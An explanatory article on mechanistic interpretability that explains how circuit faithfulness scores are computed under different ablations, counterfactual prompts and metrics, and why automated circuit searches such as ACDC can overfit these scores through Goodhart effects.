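# What happens to faithfulness scores when the search for explanations is automated

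## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of the research on language models involves finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for most of its behaviour on a narrow task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. Search algorithms, and more recently agents built on language models, now do much of this work.

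An automated search needs a number to rank candidate circuits, usually a faithfulness score. To compute it, a researcher disables everything in the network outside the candidate circuit and measures how closely the output matches that of the intact network. Researchers often use the same score to judge what the search returned. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score can determine both which connections a search keeps and which candidate researchers present as the explanation. This is a problem because a search that selects for high scores will return high-scoring circuits whether or not they describe what the network does.

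### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of component change the stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small ordinary neural networks) transform the information at each position separately. Each component takes the current stream as input and adds its output back in. The stream at any layer therefore equals the original token embeddings plus the sum of everything the earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw number for each possible next token,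 and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split a component's input by origin. A head in the ninth layer receives a separate contribution from every head and MLP in the eight layers before it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with each component as a node and each contribution as an arrow, or edge.

GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI language model that most circuit studies use, has 144 heads and twelve MLPs across twelve layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes, including the token input and the final logits, and about 32,000 edges. There are so many edges partly because each head has three separate inputs: its query and key determine which positions it attends to, and its value determines what it carries over. A head in the last layer has 144 possible sources for each input, which makes 432 incoming edges. Newer models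 have far larger graphs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports 195,865 edges for Qwen 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, excluding the early layers.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. Everything outside it is its complement. Any subset of the edges is a candidate, so GPT-2 small has roughly 2^32,000 candidates, too many for any search to try them all. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model. They commonly use heads and MLPs as nodes, but a node can also be a single neuron. A circuit in this sense shows only how the parts are connected. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, but left it to people to work out what each part computes.

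### One task and its counterfactual

Researchers define a behaviour by writing a set of prompts that elicit it. The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed in GPT-2 small. One of the prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time.

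Each prompt of this kind, called the clean input, is paired with a counterfactual input, which many papers call the corrupted input. For IOI, the counterfactual input is the same sentence with three unrelated names: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out an answer. Activations from this prompt therefore reflect the sentence's general structure but lack the information needed to solve the task.

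The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to reduce attention to "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

### Computing the score

Ablation means replacing an internal activation during a run of the model, so as to remove the information it carries. With invented numbers, scoring a candidate IOI circuit on one prompt goes like this:

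1. Run the intact model on the counterfactual prompt and store the value that every edge carries.
2. Run the intact model on the clean prompt. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 15.0 and the logit for "John" is 11.0. The logit difference, right answer minus wrong answer, is 4.0.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite every edge in the complement with its stored value. The components in the circuit compute as usual on whatever now reaches them. Suppose the logits come out at 14.2 and 10.7, a difference of 3.5.
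4. Divide 3.5 by 4.0. The circuit has recovered 87.5% of the logit difference.

In practice, researchers average over many prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more widely than the full model does, and a negative score means it ranks the wrong name above the right one. For the hand-made circuit, Wang and colleagues found a difference of 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit fell short of this by 0.46, which gives a score of 87%. They replaced activations with averages over the three-name prompts rather than values from a single such prompt, and choices like this can change the score considerably.

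A common variant also subtracts the value measured when the circuit is empty. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ a circuit with no edges. If the empty circuit in the example still showed a difference of 0.5, the score would be 3.0 / 3.5, or about 86%. For IOI the correction should be small, because with every edge overwritten the model is effectively running the counterfactual prompt, where neither Mary nor John appears. Barez and colleagues warn that normalised ratios like this can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, particularly when the denominator is close to zero.

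The logit difference depends on two tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A circuit could preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" exactly while ranking "the" above both. Many studies therefore use the KL divergence, which compares whole distributions. If p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t and q(t) the probability under the ablated model, then KL is the sum over all tokens of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit, so a raw value is hard to read. Khadka normalises it:

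f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. If KL_cut is 2.0 and the circuit's divergence is 0.2, then f = 0.9. A perfect match gives f = 1, the empty circuit gives f = 0, and a circuit that does worse than the empty one gives a negative f.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Faithfulness is one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues set for circuits, and later work has largely kept them. They call a circuit C faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference and F(M) is the full model's. This gap is another form of the faithfulness score.

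A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical routes to the answer, C1 and C2, either of which is enough. C1 alone gets a perfect faithfulness score but omits half the mechanism. Their test for completeness is to remove the same set of components K from the circuit and the model, then compare how well each still performs the task. The difference, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, should be small for every K inside C. If C and K are both C1, the circuit is left empty and fails, while the model still succeeds using C2. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do other things took over.

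A circuit is minimal if none of its components is idle. For each component v, there should be some set K such that, once K has been removed, removing v as well makes a clear difference to F. K has to be removed first because of the same redundancy. In a circuit that contains both C1 and C2, removing part of C1 changes nothing until C2 has been removed.

Their own circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads passed narrowly, contributing only about 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Testing randomly chosen sets K and whole groups of heads revealed little, but a greedy search for the most damaging K found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a full-model logit difference of 3.56. They also scored a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its shortfall was 0.1, no worse than the full circuit's,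 and only the completeness tests showed how much it lacked. The faithfulness score is much easier to report, since an exhaustive completeness test would need every subset of the circuit.

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, as Miller and colleagues note. If C is M, the complement is empty, so the ablation changes nothing and the score is 100%. Removing any K from both C and M leaves identical models, so completeness holds too. Such a circuit is uninformative, but only its size counts against it, so every search has to balance score against size. On IOI, two of the methods that Khadka compared produced circuits with 211 edges at f = 0.90 and 1,123 edges at f = 0.96. Ranking them requires deciding how much the score must improve to justify an extra edge, which is why careful comparisons hold either the size or the score fixed.

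### The score and the property

The term "faithful" was applied to explanations before it was applied to circuits. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use faithfulness to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they argue for treating it as a matter of degree. A faithful circuit, in this sense, describes the computation the intact model performs. The faithfulness score instead measures how closely two outputs agree when most of the model behind one of them has been overwritten. To conclude from a high score that a circuit is faithful, one has to infer that a subgraph able to produce the output alone probably also produces it in normal operation.

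The inference is often reasonable, but the model with two routes shows one way it can fail. Geng and colleagues describe a less obvious one, which they call context distortion. In the intact model, a head computes on the sum of everything upstream. During scoring, most of that sum comes from a different prompt, so the head receives an input it would not get in normal use, and its output changes. A circuit can then score well because its parts happen to suit the replacement values. Barez and colleagues would add that the score measures only sufficiency, which is whether the circuit alone keeps the behaviour going. Testing necessity, which is whether the behaviour collapses without the circuit, takes a separate experiment that ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running.

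### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Marilyn Strathern's more familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which are relevant to circuits. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball, so choosing the candidates with the highest scores selects partly for the mismatch between measure and goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike any in which the correlation held.

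Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% score for the hand-made IOI circuit after they had traced effects back from the output, looked at where each head attended, and checked separately that the name movers copy names in general (more than 95% of the time, by their measure, against under 20% for an average head). The score wasn't wholly independent evidence, because effects on the logit difference had also guided the tracing, but the circuit could still have failed the test. An automated search that keeps an edge because it helps the score offers no comparable test, since the procedure is designed to produce a high score. It also tests thousands of candidates, including many that no analyst would have proposed. Some score well because they describe the model and others because they suit the ablation, and the more candidates a search can reach, the likelier it is that the winner scores well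 because it suits the ablation. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that a score validated on one set of systems is not guaranteed to be valid on a new set that people built to maximise it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is very wrong. With some distributions of error, further optimization is merely useless, but with long-tailed ones it can move the result further from the true goal.

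An extreme case comes from an older type of explanation, which highlights the words that mattered to a text classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a classifier in a program that detects when an evaluator has removed words and then answers so as to raise the score. This raised one faithfulness metric on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary text. The researchers cheated deliberately and altered the model's behaviour, whereas a circuit search cannot alter that behaviour. But circuit scores share the weakness they exploited, because they are also computed under conditions that normal use never produces.

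Ordinary searches show milder effects. The hand analysis of IOI found heads that make the right answer less likely. Removing them increases the logit difference. When Conmy and colleagues ran their search with the logit difference as the objective, it never recovered these heads, although they are as much a part of the model's computation as the name movers.

Geng and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks. They counted misrankings, cases where the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on unseen prompts. The KL score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task, when the candidates were made by random swaps in known circuits, and 13.2% to 24.4% when they were the outputs of four search methods. Goodhart's law predicts a gap in this direction, but part of it may arise because search outputs probably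 differ less in quality than random edits do, and pairs of similar quality are easier to misrank.

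## Choosing the ablation, the counterfactual inputs and the score

Wang and colleagues got a faithfulness score of 87% for their IOI circuit by ablating whole heads rather than single edges, replacing activations with averages, and doing this only at certain positions in the sentence. The alternatives to each of these choices were also reasonable. Miller and colleagues break the design of a faithfulness test into six choices and compare seven published studies, no two of which made the same six. The table lists the options and shows which were used in two of those studies, the test of the hand-made IOI circuit and the automated search by Conmy and colleagues.

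| Choice | Options | Hand-made IOI circuit | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs; heads split into query, key and value; single neurons; sparse features | heads | heads and MLPs |
| Component type | node; edge; branch | node | edge |
| Replacement value | zero; mean; resample; noise | mean | resample |
| Token positions | all; specific | specific | all |
| Direction | ablate a clean run; restore a counterfactual run | ablate | ablate |
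| Set | circuit; complement | complement | complement |

Sparse features are directions in activation space that a separately trained network picks out, and a branch is one path through the model from input to output. The options combine into 384 tests. Some of these make little sense, but the count leaves out the counterfactual prompts and the metric, which researchers also choose freely.

### What each choice removes

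Granularity sets the smallest piece an ablation can remove. When a node is a whole MLP, any circuit that includes it keeps everything the MLP computes, whether or not the task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from heads and whole MLPs and once from single MLP neurons. The coarse circuits were stable. In the median case, 88.6% of the components in an individual prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. But the coarse circuits were hardly specific to their task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, because much the same MLPs appeared in all of them. A second search method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Neuron-level circuits were far more specific but barely stable, with a median overlap of 3.9%.

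Node ablation replaces a component's output for everything downstream, while edge ablation replaces it only on the way to one receiver. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the edge-level test as a rule for the input to each node v:

input to v = Σ over u of [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

Here i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z(u) is what u outputs in the current run, and z′(u) is what it output on the counterfactual prompt. A node-level test lets two heads in the circuit communicate even if the circuit has no edge between them, so it tests a larger circuit than the researcher drew, which can inflate the score. Branch ablation is stricter than either because a researcher can keep an edge on one path and cut it on another, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which usually makes this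 infeasible.

The replacement value determines which information an ablation removes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts, μ, and its deviation from that average on the current prompt x, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with the deviation on another prompt. A fourth option, adding random noise to the token embeddings, has largely fallen out of use.

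For IOI, μ includes the fact that the next word should be a name. Under zero ablation, a circuit passes only if it contains the components that establish this. Under mean or resample ablation, the ablated heads still supply it, so a circuit can pass without those components. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. Mean ablation also required a careful choice of reference set. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name occurs twice. They instead averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

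Resampling only sets a component to a value the model really produces, which is the usual argument for it, but the resulting combination of values may be one the model never produces. For example, if two numbers inside a model are always equal, taking one of them from another prompt can create an unequal pair. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, swapping coordinates between natural activations must eventually produce such states. A circuit test replaces thousands of edges at once, so resampling can produce them there too, though it probably disturbs the model less than zeroing does.

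A circuit can also specify where in the sentence each head matters. If it doesn't, the search has to pool an edge's effects over all positions, and effects with opposite signs can cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed. Ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Specifying positions also makes the test stricter, because a head is spared ablation only at the words where the circuit includes it. But the prompts then have to line up word for word, or someone has to label the corresponding spans in each sentence. Haklay and colleagues had a language model do the labelling.

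Direction and set together give four tests:

- Run the clean prompt and ablate the complement. Performance should survive. This is the standard faithfulness test.
- Run the clean prompt and ablate the circuit. Performance should collapse.
- Run the counterfactual prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Performance should return.
- Run the counterfactual prompt and restore the complement's clean activations. Performance should stay absent.

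Ablating the complement confines the clean signal to the circuit, but Miller and colleagues point out that when the circuit is restored instead, the restored activations can spread that signal along edges outside it.

Whether a search ablates components or restores them also affects which ones it finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare two toy circuits. If component C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one after both are ablated does not bring it back. If C needs only one of them, ablating one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one after both are ablated brings the behaviour back. A search that starts from the intact model and ablates one component at a time will therefore miss redundant pairs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes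 this as a general weakness of counterfactual methods when several causes are each sufficient alone.

IOI has this kind of redundancy in its backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports the AUC of different rankings for identifying these backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking that accounts for joint ablations gave 0.941 to 0.974 across all four replacement values. In this case, accounting for joint ablations improved the ranking more than changing the replacement value did.

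### One circuit under many tests

Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which is closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the median score was well over 100%. Resampling from three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, though the difference was statistically clear only for node ablation. Ablating at every position consistently lowered the score. Some combinations of settings produced scores below zero.

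The circuit did better on prompts that name the repeated person first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") than on those that name the recipient first. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few prompts probably still favours the particular names in them, which would push the model towards wrong answers instead of just removing information.

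Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. It is more sensitive to prompts where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the divisor is then close to zero. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

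Those outliers are partly an artefact of the division, but even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, because scores above 100% on some prompts can offset scores below 100% on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Their other case studies show how a replacement value can itself bias the model towards an answer. One circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model reduced it to 0%, because the counterfactual prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and so pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, though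 it did far better under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the researchers who found it, because they only wanted to locate where recall happens, but a search guided by resampling would have rejected the circuit.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in larger models. It selects circuits with resample ablation, then retests some of them with mean ablation. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, accuracy dropped to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits that still performed well after a change of ablation generally kept most of the graph, which makes them less useful as explanations.

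Changing the ablation can overturn a scientific conclusion as well as change a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work best on that band, which would suggest that the model has specialised mechanisms for it. Under resample ablation, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation it was significant in none, and under zero ablation it vanished, even reversing in two models. The paper attributes the original effect to the resampled activations. The mean-ablation comparison is weak evidence for the larger models, where the baseline circuit's accuracy was close to zero. By contrast, Li and Subramani's findings held when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

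### A compiled model with two right answers

With a trained model, we can't rule out that some tests are better than others at finding the true circuit. Miller and colleagues examined this with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so how the model works is known in advance. Their main example, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

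One edge runs from the input straight to the attention head that does the averaging. The head uses only one thing from this edge, the position of each character. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on how one cuts it:

1. Under zero ablation, cutting the edge wipes out the positions. The head can no longer compute the right proportions, so the circuit has to include the edge.
2. Under resample ablation, the edge carries its value from another string. The third position is the third position in every string, so the head still receives the information it needs. Cutting the edge costs nothing, and the smallest faithful circuit leaves it out.

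Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as their reference when they tested three search methods on this model. All three searches used resampling, or an approximation to it, so they left out edges that resampling makes dispensable, which counted as errors in the comparison. Two of the methods selected whole nodes, although the reference consisted of edges. Miller and colleagues switched to the resampling circuit as the reference and made every method select edges. All three methods then recovered the reference perfectly on this model and on a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

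The program was the same throughout, so studying the weights further could not settle which circuit is right. The answer depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Judging a search by its overlap with a published circuit can therefore mislead, because the overlap may be low only because the search used a different ablation from the one used to find the published circuit.

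### How the counterfactual defines the task

Resampling tests only what differs between the clean prompt and its counterfactual. Anything the two prompts share survives the ablation, so the circuit doesn't need to include the components that compute it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark. Using an Italian translation of the prompt instead identifies the components that track the language, and may not affect factual recall.

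The choice is less obvious when two counterfactuals look alike. Take the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers have used both of the following:

- Three new names, as in Wang and colleagues' work: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to".
- One new name, as in Hanna and colleagues' work: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to".

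Neither counterfactual gives the model a reason to prefer Mary to John, but a circuit needs different edges to score well with each. GPT-2's attention heads can only look backwards, so everything the model computes before it reaches "Sally" is identical to what it computes on the original prompt. A search can cut any edge at those earlier positions without affecting the score. These edges include the ones through the heads in the hand-made circuit that copy "John" onto the word after its first appearance, and those through whatever prepares "Mary" for copying. With three new names, cutting the same edges removes "John" and "Mary" from the computation. A search that uses the Sally prompt can therefore return a smaller circuit with an equally high score, but that circuit would explain only what happens from the second "John" onwards.

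A third option keeps both names and swaps their roles, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John, so the empty circuit has a strongly negative logit difference. This affects any score that subtracts the empty circuit's value. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and a circuit has one of 2.0. If the empty circuit gives 0, the score is 2.0 / 4.0, or 50%. If it gives −4.0, the score is 6.0 / 8.0, or 75%. The circuit performs equally well in both cases, but the lower baseline raises the percentage.

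All of these counterfactuals keep the sentence structure, so none tests how the model works out that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want that mechanism in the circuit, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these reveal what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend changing everything the hypothesis covers, which for IOI means all the names.

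The counterfactual doesn't always matter this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM-3, a language model trained on proteins, detects repeated segments. It compared circuits from four kinds of counterfactual, made by substituting, masking or shuffling parts of the sequence, and found that the choice changed how compact the circuit was more than it changed the underlying mechanism. One likely reason is that all four destroyed the same repeat.

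### Optimal ablation

Replacing an activation can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the intended effect, but it can also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing. The sports example shows it plainly, since an activation that says "basketball" does more damage than one that says nothing. They propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

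a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with the component set to a, M)

L measures how far the altered model's output is from the normal output, and the average runs over the task's prompts. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean.

They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. Any such method, including zero, mean and random resampling, amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution. Its average damage is therefore an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the least damaging constant, a*. Since a* carries no more information about the prompt than these methods do, any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

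The extra damage was large. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling from random IOI prompts. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the lowest KL divergence found with optimal ablation was 88% lower than with random resampling and 32% lower than with matched counterfactual prompts. They also argue that matched prompts leak information, because a counterfactual shares most of its words with the original.

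Li and Janson also cite the hand-made circuits as evidence that optimal ablation is the better method. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit they found of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had a divergence 84 to 85% lower. They consider the smaller gap more plausible because careful human analysis presumably found the important parts. This argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is close to correct, which is what the score is supposed to test.

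Optimal ablation has a drawback for automated search. The constants can't indicate which name is right in a given prompt, but they can supply anything that is true of every prompt in the task, and training favors constants that do. Li and Janson's own search learns the constants and the circuit together, so each is fitted to the other, and the search has thousands of extra parameters with which to raise the score. It might be fairer to fit the constants on one set of prompts and report the score on another, though they could still compensate for missing parts of the mechanism.

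### Pruning instead of patching

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that the popular ablations remove too little. They compared the values on GPT-2 small's edges for IOI prompts with the values that replace them in ablation. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resampling from a counterfactual, compared with 0.597 for a completely different sentence. They conclude that ablated edges still carry a lot of information and that researchers should prune edges instead, which amounts to zero ablation.

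They then retested circuits by pruning. An IOI circuit with 2.45% of the edges, found by the search method of Conmy and colleagues, chose the right name 51.6% of the time, about as often as guessing would. They also tested a circuit from their own method, DiscoGP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. That circuit had 2.97% of the edges and chose the right name 100% of the time.

The similarity figures show that a patching test examines only a small part of each activation. But leakage depends on whether the unchanged part contains the answer. A three-name prompt does not supply the answer, so patching leaks only context, such as the sentence structure and the expectation of a name. As with X-Proportion, whether that makes the test too lenient depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

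The comparison between the two circuits is also uneven. The first search selected edges by patching, but its circuit was tested by pruning, whereas DiscoGP trained for pruning from the start. The 51.6% shows that the patching circuit can't do the task alone, but not that DiscoGP's circuit better describes the intact model, where no edge is ever zero.

High scores under zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to low-resource languages, used zero ablation to test a circuit of attention heads and a comparison set labelled "near-zero". In the three-billion-parameter model, keeping only the comparison set gave the highest score on several languages, yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference, or that the heads were redundant.

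Yu and colleagues also criticise the usual metrics. They argue that outliers can distort an average logit difference, and that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. They measure accuracy instead, which is easy to interpret but doesn't distinguish a circuit that barely prefers the right answer from one that matches the model's full confidence.

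### Recovering performance or matching the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers have been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to find every component that affects the task, including those that hurt. They give each goal its own metric. Both start from f, the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers after subtracting the empty circuit's value, and both combine results over a range of circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

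- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

Suppose a circuit with half the edges has f = 1.3 because it omits heads that suppress the right answer. The extra 0.3 improves the circuit's CPR but counts as an error in its CMD. In GPT-2, a search that maximises CPR is therefore likely to drop the heads that suppress the correct name. CMD suits explaining what the model does, and CPR suits finding what makes it succeed.

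CMD is also biased. Some methods rank components by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, so they add harmful components early. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that this lowers f and raises CMD, which penalises a method for correctly identifying parts of the model.

Combining scores across circuit sizes avoids choosing a single arbitrary cut-off, but comparing circuits made of nodes, edges and neurons still requires a common unit of size. Mueller and colleagues count edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and a neuron counts as a proportionate fraction of its node's outgoing edges. Node-level circuits do badly by this standard, partly because each node adds so many edges to the count.

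Their benchmark also shows how much a search gains when the final test uses the same ablation. They ran edge attribution patching, a fast search that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, with counterfactual, mean and optimal replacement values, and tested all the results with counterfactual values. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the counterfactual search scored best, with a CMD of 0.03, against 0.29 with mean values and 0.30 with optimal ones. They also tried a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where they could check directly how well each search ranked the true edges above the rest. The counterfactual search did worst there, with an AUC of 0.73, against 0.78 with mean values and 0.77 with optimal ones. That is a small difference on a single model, but it suggests that much of the tenfold advantage in CMD came from using the same ablation as the test.

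### What to settle before a search

A researcher who tries several tests and reports the one with the highest score has added another round of selection to the search. The candidates may not have changed, but the reported score benefits from more optimisation pressure than the search alone applied. Fixing the test in advance prevents this, and some of the decisions follow directly from the claim the researcher wants to make:

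- State what the circuit should explain and what it may take for granted. If it should explain how the model recognises the task, use zero ablation, or counterfactuals that disrupt the task's format. If the format is given, use mean or resample ablation.
- Test the circuit in the form in which the search returns it. A set of edges needs edge-level ablation, and a circuit with specified positions needs ablation at all the others.
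- Fix one counterfactual for each prompt and publish the pairs. For mean ablation, record the reference set, its size and whether the averages are separate for each template.
- Choose between recovering performance and matching the model, then write down the exact formula, including the order of averaging and the score of the empty circuit.
- Save the score for every prompt. An average can't be broken down afterwards, and the spread may reveal a template on which the circuit fails.

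It makes sense to use the same ablation in the search and the main test, since a mismatch can make a sound search look like a failure. A second ablation, chosen beforehand and not used in the search, then shows how far the result generalizes. A circuit that fails this second test may still correctly answer a narrower question, provided the researcher states that narrower scope. *Circuit Condensation*, for example, states that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

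## How each search method raises the score

Once researchers have fixed the ablation, the prompts and the score, an algorithm can choose the circuit. Algorithms differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard a search selects for a high score. This depends on how many candidates the search can reach and how directly the score guides it. Some methods measure the score after every change to the circuit, while others choose all the edges before testing any candidate.

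### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues call their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and sort the nodes so that those nearest the output come first.
2. Take one edge into the current node. Ablate it together with every edge removed so far, and measure the KL divergence from the intact model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
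4. Repeat for every edge into this node, then move on to the next node.

ACDC bases each decision on an actual measurement of the current circuit, so it follows the score closely. But it considers each edge only once and never restores one it has removed. The threshold also limits how much further a single cut can move the circuit from the model, but not the total. With τ = 0.01, a hundred cuts that each add 0.009 leave the circuit 0.9 further from the model. The order in which ACDC considers the edges can also matter, and on one task it changed the result.

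ACDC can work very well. On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

A search that follows the score as closely as ACDC does is sensitive to the choice of score. Conmy and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well ACDC picked out the edges of reference circuits. When they replaced KL divergence with the logit difference on IOI, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. A similar change on greater-than lowered it from 0.85 to 0.46. With the same changes, a cruder method that ranks components by gradients improved slightly, from 0.79 to 0.84 on IOI and from 0.69 to 0.71 on greater-than. On a third task, ACDC did well with either score. The reference circuits are imperfect, so these results are only suggestive.

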